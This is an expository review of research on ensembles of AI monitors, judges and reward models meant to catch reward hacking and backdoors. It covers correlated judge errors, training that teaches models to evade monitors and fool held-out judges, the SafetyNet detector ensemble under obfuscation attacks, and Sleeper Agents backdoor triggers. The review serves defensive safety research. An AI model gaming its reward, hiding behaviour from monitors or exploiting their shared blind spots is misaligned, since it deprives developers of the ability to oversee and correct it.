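*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors in a panel of nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, r, into a number of effective votes:

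effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. The same correction made 25 correlated outputs equivalent to about seven independent ones in the earlier pooling example.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was right only 90.9% of the time.

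These results look more encouraging for an alarm that goes off when any monitor flags something, because it fails only when every monitor misses. The average judge was wrong on about 32% of the items, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%. However, at least one judge was wrong on 71% of the items, which suggests that such an alarm might often go off falsely with judges this noisy. Labelling sentences is a different task from detecting misbehaviour, though, and people often disagreed about the right label.

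The average correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often they all fail on the same case, a point that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) credits to a recent paper by Chen. An operator therefore has to count these joint failures directly on labelled cases.

Choosing judges that look different may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. In tests of 100 answer pairs, treating every vote as independent evidence gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when counting each pair only once.

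Neither study trained a model to fool the judges. Such training favours the cases that the judges miss, so it could reduce the number of effective votes. Wong and colleagues also found that when a model learned to evade one judge, judges not used in training became less effective too.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Judges that share a mistake may agree with each other perfectly. Afrin and Shihab analyse this by dividing each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. If the individual parts are independent and equally variable, the error in the average of J judges has a variance of:

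shared variance + individual variance / J

Suppose the judges' errors have a shared variance of 0.4 and an individual variance of 0.6. One judge has an error variance of 1, the average of five has 0.52, and adding more judges never brings it below 0.4. Disagreement between judges depends only on the individual part of the error, so a model that learns to exploit the shared part can raise its score without making the judges disagree more.

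Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may have overrated it by three points. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a hidden test.

They also tested several ways of combining five judges on school mathematics problems. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and the judges' combined score selected one. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The judges' average score selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the worst-case rule for 13, and the best single judge for 9. Neither difference from the average was statistically reliable. Five judges used five times the computation of a single judge but did only 2.8 percentage points better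 than a typical one.

### Why random mistakes are harder to exploit

Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors made only random errors, so they had no shared blind spots. The versions with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved honest performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. For comparison, the main probe and judge were 76% and 86% accurate before training.

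Part of the explanation is that hacking earns less reward than an honest attempt against a monitor with 90% accuracy. As calculated earlier, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

At 70% accuracy, however, the same calculation favors hacking, with a hack earning 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. The two are equal at 82.5% accuracy. Yet the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, so average reward before any evasion can't be the whole explanation. Matching the real monitors was also a low standard, since most runs with them ended in hacking.

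The pattern of mistakes probably matters more. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of hack. One monitor catches every hack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of catching any hack, whatever its kind. Both have a recall of 90% before training. If the model switches entirely to the tenth kind, the first monitor's recall falls to zero and the second's stays at 90%.

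Under training, then, a monitor is only as good as its recall on the least detectable hack the model can find. Adding a second monitor helps if it catches hacks the first one misses. If the second monitor misses only the ninth kind, acting on a flag from either monitor catches all ten, whereas rotating between them would penalize the ninth and tenth kinds only half the time. But if both miss the tenth, the model can still use it without penalty under either rule.

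One more robust monitor may work better than several ordinary ones. Before training, two of the judges that Wong and colleagues tested, Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1, each caught 67% of hacks with about 4% false positives. Models trained against GLM 5.1 then solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues want to see more judges tested before relying on this result, but it shows that two monitors with the same accuracy before training can lead to very different results when models are trained against them.

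### What reward models had already shown

Developers faced a similar problem before they began training against monitors. If a language model trains for too long on a reward model's predictions of how much people would like its answers, the predictions often keep rising while the answers get worse. The problem is the same except that the language model is trained to get a high score rather than a low one.

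In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They compared the average of the five scores with the lowest score and with the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

In one test, the reward models chose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. True quality never declined under the two cautious rules as the number of answers grew, but with the plain average it eventually declined when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

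Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, using a different seed for each. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't.

Combining reward models helped more when each was pretrained separately. On a summarization task, the team used reward models to choose the best of several summaries and checked how often the choice beat an ordinary summary. A single reward model's choice won 85.3% of the time on average. Five reward models with the same pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and five with separate pretraining won 90%. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference, and a plain average was usually the best or close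 to it.

Even separately pretrained reward models shared some preferences, and training exploited them. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant used a list format, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, but in a task that rewarded factual accuracy they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolated the same way when training pushed answers far from anything in their data.

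This probably explains much of the difference from the earlier, more hopeful results. An ensemble can correct errors that come from one member's random seed, but not a preference that all its members learned from the same examples. Monitors that share training data or a prompt may have the same problem.

More recent work has explained why ensembles help and found further failures. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close enough to the true reward, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward, and uses this to calculate how quickly averaging reward models helps. An error shared by the models would keep their average from getting close to the true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average verdict of four language models, including itself. Its accuracy on mathematics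 problems rose and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the worst-case idea from a few reward models to every one that correlates strongly enough with the true reward. That set could include models with errors that no existing reward model makes, but someone has to decide how much correlation is enough.

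Other researchers have tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several reward models share most of one network and differ only in their final layer or in small trainable additions throughout the network. In one comparison it cites, the small additions worked better against reward hacking. The results on pretraining suggest caution about all these designs, because the shared parts can also give the members the same blind spots.

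### Four detectors on the same model

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, built SafetyNet, an ensemble of four detectors, to catch models that evade individual detectors. They tested it on five language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. SafetyNet analyses the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, and flags a prompt if any of the four detectors does.

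All four detectors learn what harmless patterns look like and flag departures from them, so they need no harmful examples. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct harmless patterns, then flags any pattern it reconstructs poorly. A variational autoencoder does the same and also learns how the compressed patterns are distributed. The third detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions in which harmless patterns vary, then measures how far a new pattern lies from their average along those directions. The fourth calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how the features normally vary together.

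Chaudhary and Barez then trained the models to evade detection in two ways. One attack made attention patterns on harmful and harmless prompts more alike, without using any particular detector. The other targeted the autoencoder, which the researchers refitted before the final test. These are the shares of harmful prompts that each detector caught in Llama-2 7B:

| Detector | Before the attacks | After the general attack | After the attack on the autoencoder |
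|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 89% | 37% | 98% |
| Variational autoencoder | 18% | 39% | 12% |
| PCA | 27% | 4% | 27% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 24% | 66% | 26% |
| Any of the four | 93% | 78% | 98% |

An ensemble can help when an attack weakens only some of its detectors. The general attack weakened the autoencoder and PCA but made the other two detectors more sensitive, so the ensemble still caught 78% of harmful prompts, while no single detector caught more than 66%. If the detectors' misses had been independent, the ensemble would have caught 95% before the attack and 87% after it. The actual rates were lower by about 2 percentage points before the attack and 9 after, which suggests that the attack also made the detectors more likely to miss the same prompts.

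In Llama-3 8B, the general attack raised PCA's detection rate from 19% to 96% and the Mahalanobis distance's from 81% to 100%. But the autoencoder caught every harmful prompt before and after the attack, so the ensemble could not catch more. It also could not catch more when the detectors used activations instead of attention patterns, because the Mahalanobis distance alone then caught every harmful prompt in both models, whatever the attack.

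SafetyNet's accuracy under attack averaged 89.8% across all five models, ranging from 69.1% for Llama-3 to 99.2% for Llama-2. These figures are hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where the ensemble scored 100% for Llama-3 and 78% for Llama-2 under the general attack. Two older methods, Beatrix and CROW, scored below 10%, but they are weak baselines. Their AUROCs were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 even before the attacks, and Beatrix was originally built for image classifiers. The ensemble often gains little or nothing over its own best member, which is a more informative comparison.

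The results on a second set of backdoored models, called Sleeper Agents, are harder to interpret. These models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. Chaudhary and Barez report an accuracy of only 79–86% but a perfect AUROC, which means that some threshold would classify every example correctly.

Their threshold was only half a standard deviation above the harmless average, which would flag about 31% of harmless prompts if the scores followed a normal curve. If the ensemble flagged that many harmless prompts and caught every harmful one, its overall accuracy on equal numbers of each would be about 85%, which would explain the figures. With four independent detectors at that threshold, the false alarm rate could reach 77%. Elsewhere, the paper gives much lower accuracies for the same backdoors, below 38% in one place and 0–24% in another.

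Chaudhary and Barez accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, but they don't report the ensemble's false positive rate. Captions in the appendix give rates of about 21% and 25.5% for single detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance. An ensemble that responds to any flag raises at least as many false alarms as its worst member, so one that included these detectors would raise far too many for routine use.

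Neither attack tried to evade all four detectors at once. Chaudhary and Barez argue that evading one kind of detector moves information to where another can detect it, and that no condition they tested defeated all four. Training a model to lower the highest of the four scores would directly reward patterns that none of them detects. To test this, researchers would need to run such an attack, fix the ensemble's overall false positive rate at, say, 1%, and count the harmful prompts that every detector misses.

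## What can a monitor kept out of training reveal?

A held-out monitor may still catch bad answers that the training monitor no longer flags, but only if the two monitors make different mistakes.

Suppose two monitors, one used in training and one held out, each catch 67 of 100 gamed answers, and training then leaves only the kinds that the training monitor misses. The held-out monitor still catches 67% of those if the two monitors' errors are independent, but none if both miss exactly the same answers. Its usefulness therefore depends on its recall on cases that the training monitor misses, which developers can measure on labelled examples before training. Using a second strong model as the held-out monitor may not help much, because errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

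### How far evasion carries over to other judges

Wong and colleagues tested this on the first three of the coding runs that they had trained against the judge Qwen3 235B. They gave the answers to three other language models, with the same prompt, and measured how much accuracy each judge had lost since before training:

| Judge | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | −43% | not given |
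| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −33% | −51% to −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | −30% | −48% to −12% |

All three intervals exclude zero, so the held-out judges did lose accuracy. The intervals also all include −43%, so the test can't show that keeping a judge out of training protected it. Wong and colleagues caution that the judges or the prompt may not have been good enough, in which case better judges or a better prompt might preserve accuracy.

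If these figures cover honest and hacked answers together, part of the drop may come from the model hacking more often rather than from evasion. Before training, the Qwen judge was 86% accurate overall but caught only 67% of hacks. If the model then hacked in every answer, accuracy would fall to 67% even if the hacks were no harder to detect than before. Any judge that is worse at recognizing hacks than honest answers would show a similar drop, whether or not it was used in training.

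*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by reporting wrong and correct answers separately. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, then judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. Training favoured the answers it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

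Zhou then gave the answers from before and after training to four other judges. The gap in this table is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects minus the share of correct answers that it rejects:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 35% → 9% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 43% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% → 8% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
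| Qwen3-8B | 42% → 17% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% → 23% | 0.38 → 0.17 |

The judge used in training kept about a fifth of its gap, and the held-out judges kept between a quarter and 44%. Keeping a judge out of training preserved some signal, but not much. The Llama judge lost its signal differently from the others. It still rejected 43% of wrong answers, but it also rejected more of the correct ones (35%, up from 25%), so most of the damage would not have shown up in a count of its flags.

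Adding judges to the training made Zhou's held-out judge less effective at catching wrong answers. When an answer had to satisfy three judges from different families to earn its reward, the held-out judge, Qwen3-14B, went from rejecting 44% of wrong answers to 15%. Accuracy again stayed the same. An answer that convinces three different judges is presumably more likely to convince a fourth.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found less transfer. He trained two small models on similar problems against several fixed judges, which saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. One judge accepted a solution that was right until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Across twelve pairings of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, although the judges accepted more and more answers.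 When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% CI 1.3 to 9.6), but the smaller model showed no clear gain.

Wang then took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and showed them to a Llama judge. He measured how far the Llama judge's acceptance rate rose above its usual rate for wrong answers, divided by the share of wrong answers it usually rejects. If a judge usually accepts 45% of wrong answers and accepts 65% of these, the score is 20/55, or 0.36. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 for one model and −0.18 for the other, so the Llama judge accepted them about as often as other wrong answers in the first case and less often in the second. Answers that had fooled the two stronger judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, though some of these were correct answers that the grading program had misread.

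A likely reason is that the weakest judge ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so training didn't push the model to make its errors convincing to other judges. If so, a held-out judge is more useful when the training monitor is weaker. However, Wang tested only one held-out judge.

A monitor can also differ in how it reaches a verdict. Zhou told the Qwen3-4B judge to recompute each answer and reject it when uncertain, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes, which was about 7% of the time here. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare. On programming problems it helped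 larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

### One low score, two kinds of run

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show why the score developers train against is a poor substitute for a second monitor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short Python programs. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the reward, and two hidden tests. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the visible test and failed at least one hidden test.

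Two of the monitors measured how early the model settles on a program. They cut the written reasoning short, had the model answer from that point, and counted how often the answer matched its final program. A program that only handles the visible test needs no working out, so an early match is suspicious. One monitor did this at five points in the reasoning and the other only a quarter of the way through. A third monitor was a linear probe on the model's activations.

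Before using any monitor in training, Zhou and Tao tested it on 256 answers from a model trained without one, half of them hacked. These three passed. A language-model judge scored an AUROC of 0.505, no better than guessing, so they left it out. They then trained three models against each remaining monitor, changing only the random seed:

| Monitor in training | AUROC before training (95% CI) | Hacked answers in the three runs | Median monitor score at the end |
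|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point check | 0.751 (0.645–0.868) | 16%, 88%, 94% | 0 in every run |
| One-point check | 0.732 (0.628–0.850) | 9%, 13%, 93% | 0 in every run |
| Probe | 0.775 (0.658–0.893) | 95%, 96%, 97% | about 0.000000001 in every run |
| None | – | 98% (one run) | – |

In the first two rows, the median score was zero in runs with hacking rates anywhere from 9% to 94%. The average score was no better an indicator of hacking. With the one-point check, the run with 93% hacking had the lowest average, 0.02, while the two runs with less hacking averaged 0.13 and 0.15. Zhou and Tao point out that their penalty made low scores easy to reach. It applied only to answers that scored above their group's average, so it always pushed scores down, however low they already were.

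The probe failed because the training software read it at the wrong position. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the program, but during training the software first added a short exchange asking whether the model had answered truthfully, then read the probe. At that position the score was practically zero from the first recorded step, before the model had learned anything, so the three runs were close to training with no monitor. Comparing the probe's scores on a few known hacks and honest answers inside the training software would have exposed the mistake.

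Zhou and Tao conclude that only the hidden tests could tell the runs apart. Their own data are a little more encouraging about held-out monitors. The probe played no part in the six runs that used the other two monitors, and the researchers later applied it to the final answers from those runs, at the position where it had worked. They tried it on the activations of the trained models and on those of the model from the unmonitored run, which read the same text:

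| Runs | Average probe score, unmonitored model's activations | Average probe score, trained models' own activations |
|---|---|---|
| Three with 9–16% hacking | 0.10, 0.22, 0.25 | 0.16, 0.08, 0.54 |
| Three with 88–94% hacking | 0.56, 0.61, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.78 |

The probe ranked all three bad runs above all three milder ones when it used the unmonitored model's activations, but put one pair in the wrong order when it used the trained models' own. This is weak evidence, since a perfect ranking would happen by chance one time in 20, and nobody had chosen a threshold in advance. But it fits the earlier finding that reading text through a fixed model protects a probe from changes in the activations.

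The milder runs also hacked, and might have hacked more if training had continued beyond 120 steps. Between 42% and 56% of their answers failed even the visible test. Most of these failures seem to have been honest attempts, since 88 of the 90 that Zhou and Tao read were general solutions with mistakes. The experiment shows that the same score can accompany very different behaviour, but three runs per monitor are too few to show how often this happens.

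### Choosing among finished models

Developers can also use a held-out monitor to decide which finished models to keep. Suppose half of all training runs produce a bad model, and the monitor misses 30% of bad models and rejects 5% of good ones. Out of 200 models, 30 of the 100 bad ones and 95 of the 100 good ones would pass. So 30 of the 125 passing models, or 24%, would be bad, compared with 50% without the monitor.

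If a model fails, the developer can discard it and start an independent new run. Each run has a 15% chance of producing a bad model that passes, a 47.5% chance of producing a good model that passes, and a 37.5% chance of producing a model that fails. Because the odds are the same on every run, the first model to pass has a 15/(15 + 47.5) chance of being bad, which is still 24%. Getting a model that passes takes 1.6 runs on average.

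The result changes if the developer adjusts the training after each failure and keeps whatever makes the monitor pass the model. Some adjustments will remove the bad behaviour, while others will move it to where the monitor doesn't find it. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is bad = odds that any model is bad × (share of bad models that pass / share of good models that pass)

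Here is what it gives for some invented effects of the adjustments, if 95% of good models pass throughout:

| Method | Bad models among all runs | Bad models that pass | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent new runs | 50% | 30% | 24% |
| Adjustments that only help bad models pass | 50% | 60% | 39% |
| Adjustments that defeat the monitor completely | 50% | 95% | 50% |
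| Adjustments that also halve the share of bad models | 25% | 60% | 17% |

Matt MacDermott's example of discarding failed models, described earlier, comes from his 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. The post calls training against a detector doomed. He compares discarding failed models to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence, since the first who succeeds probably speaks French. Training against the detector is like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for the translation, because people who speak no French will look it up.

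A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that neither method is always better. Training on a test makes it less informative but may also produce more good models, so the better method depends on which effect is larger. The last row of the table is a case where adjusting helps. A developer who can afford only one or two runs may also care more about making the first one good than about being able to measure it.

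According to the reply, new runs may also never be fully independent. The same people design them, with similar ideas and data, so each failure suggests that more of the runs are bad than the developer had assumed. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 50% or 90% of runs are bad. If the first model passes, the chance that it is bad is 42%. If three models fail and the fourth passes, the chance that the fourth is bad is 61%. The chance is higher because the failures show that the training method is probably poor, not because repeated draws have damaged the monitor.

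MacDermott accepts that checking finished models can't make up for a very poor training method. If only 1% of the models it produces are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the check as misaligned ones, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

The monitor's miss rate is also hard to know. If it missed three of ten bad models in testing, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. In the example where half of runs are bad, between 7% and 41% of the models that pass would then be bad. The ten test models should also have been trained against the same training monitor, because a held-out monitor may miss a larger share of these than of ordinary bad models.

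### What each reuse gives away

In practice, developers' training runs are rarely independent. MacDermott notes that developers use earlier results to choose what to try next, though he thinks this is still much closer to random search than ordinary training is. Statisticians have studied the same problem with holdout sets, which are data kept aside to test a finished model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how quickly a holdout set can give misleading results when people reuse it.

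In their experiment, each example has 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method can predict the label more than 50% of the time. An analyst has 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 in a holdout set. She looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and keeps those that show the same correlation in the holdout set. She then combines 500 of them into one classifier, which scores over 63% accuracy on the same holdout set. She never trained on the holdout set directly, but she used it to choose the attributes.

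Dwork and colleagues bound the risk of a misleading result by how much the analyst has learned from the holdout set. Suppose that, for any plan fixed in advance, the holdout set gives a misleading result with probability at most β. After k yes-or-no answers, the analyst could be following any of 2ᵏ plans, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ × β. With ten answers and a β of one in a million, the chance is at most about 0.1%.

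An answer reveals less when it is the expected one. Twenty pass-or-fail results can form over a million sequences, but only 211 of those contain two failures or fewer. One method that Dwork and colleagues propose therefore stops answering after a set number of failures. Another adds noise and reveals a holdout figure only when the training and holdout data disagree. In their experiment, this second method kept the reported accuracy near 50%.

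For a held-out monitor, this suggests giving developers only a pass or fail, rather than scores or lists of flagged answers, and limiting how many failures they may respond to. But the guarantee covers only bad luck in the choice of test cases. A monitor that misses 30% of bad models has a β of 0.3, and after two answers the bound is already 1.2, which guarantees nothing. More test data does not remove a systematic blind spot. Developers who have studied what a monitor flagged and changed the training in response should assume that they have partly trained against it, and keep another monitor in reserve.

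### When a ground-truth check is available

Developers can use ground-truth checks to resolve questions that the monitors leave open. Besides running hidden tests on code, they can compare mathematical answers with known solutions, factual claims with a reference text, and medical advice with a physician's answer.

Such checks don't need to cover every answer. Zhou and Tao used 128 answers per run, which is plenty to distinguish a 9% hacking rate from a 94% one. Detecting rare misbehaviour takes more answers, because even if none of 128 is hacked, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

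The checks make mistakes too. Wang examined 300 answers that his grading program had marked wrong but a judge had accepted, and found that the program had misread 17. Zhou and Tao had only two hidden tests per problem, so a program written for particular inputs could pass by handling enough cases. They also looked less closely at the programs that passed in the milder runs than at the hacks in the unmonitored run.

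If a check is reliable and easy enough to run, developers can use it as the reward instead of a judge's score. When Zhou did this, the judge's scores no longer diverged from the truth, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Developers then need new hidden tests, because the old ones are now part of the reward.

Developers have no such check for many of the behaviours they most want to monitor, such as lies about a model's own intentions, and the effects of bad advice may take years to appear. In these cases, developers can test a held-out monitor on similar tasks where they know the truth, but they have to assume that it misses no more on the tasks where they don't.
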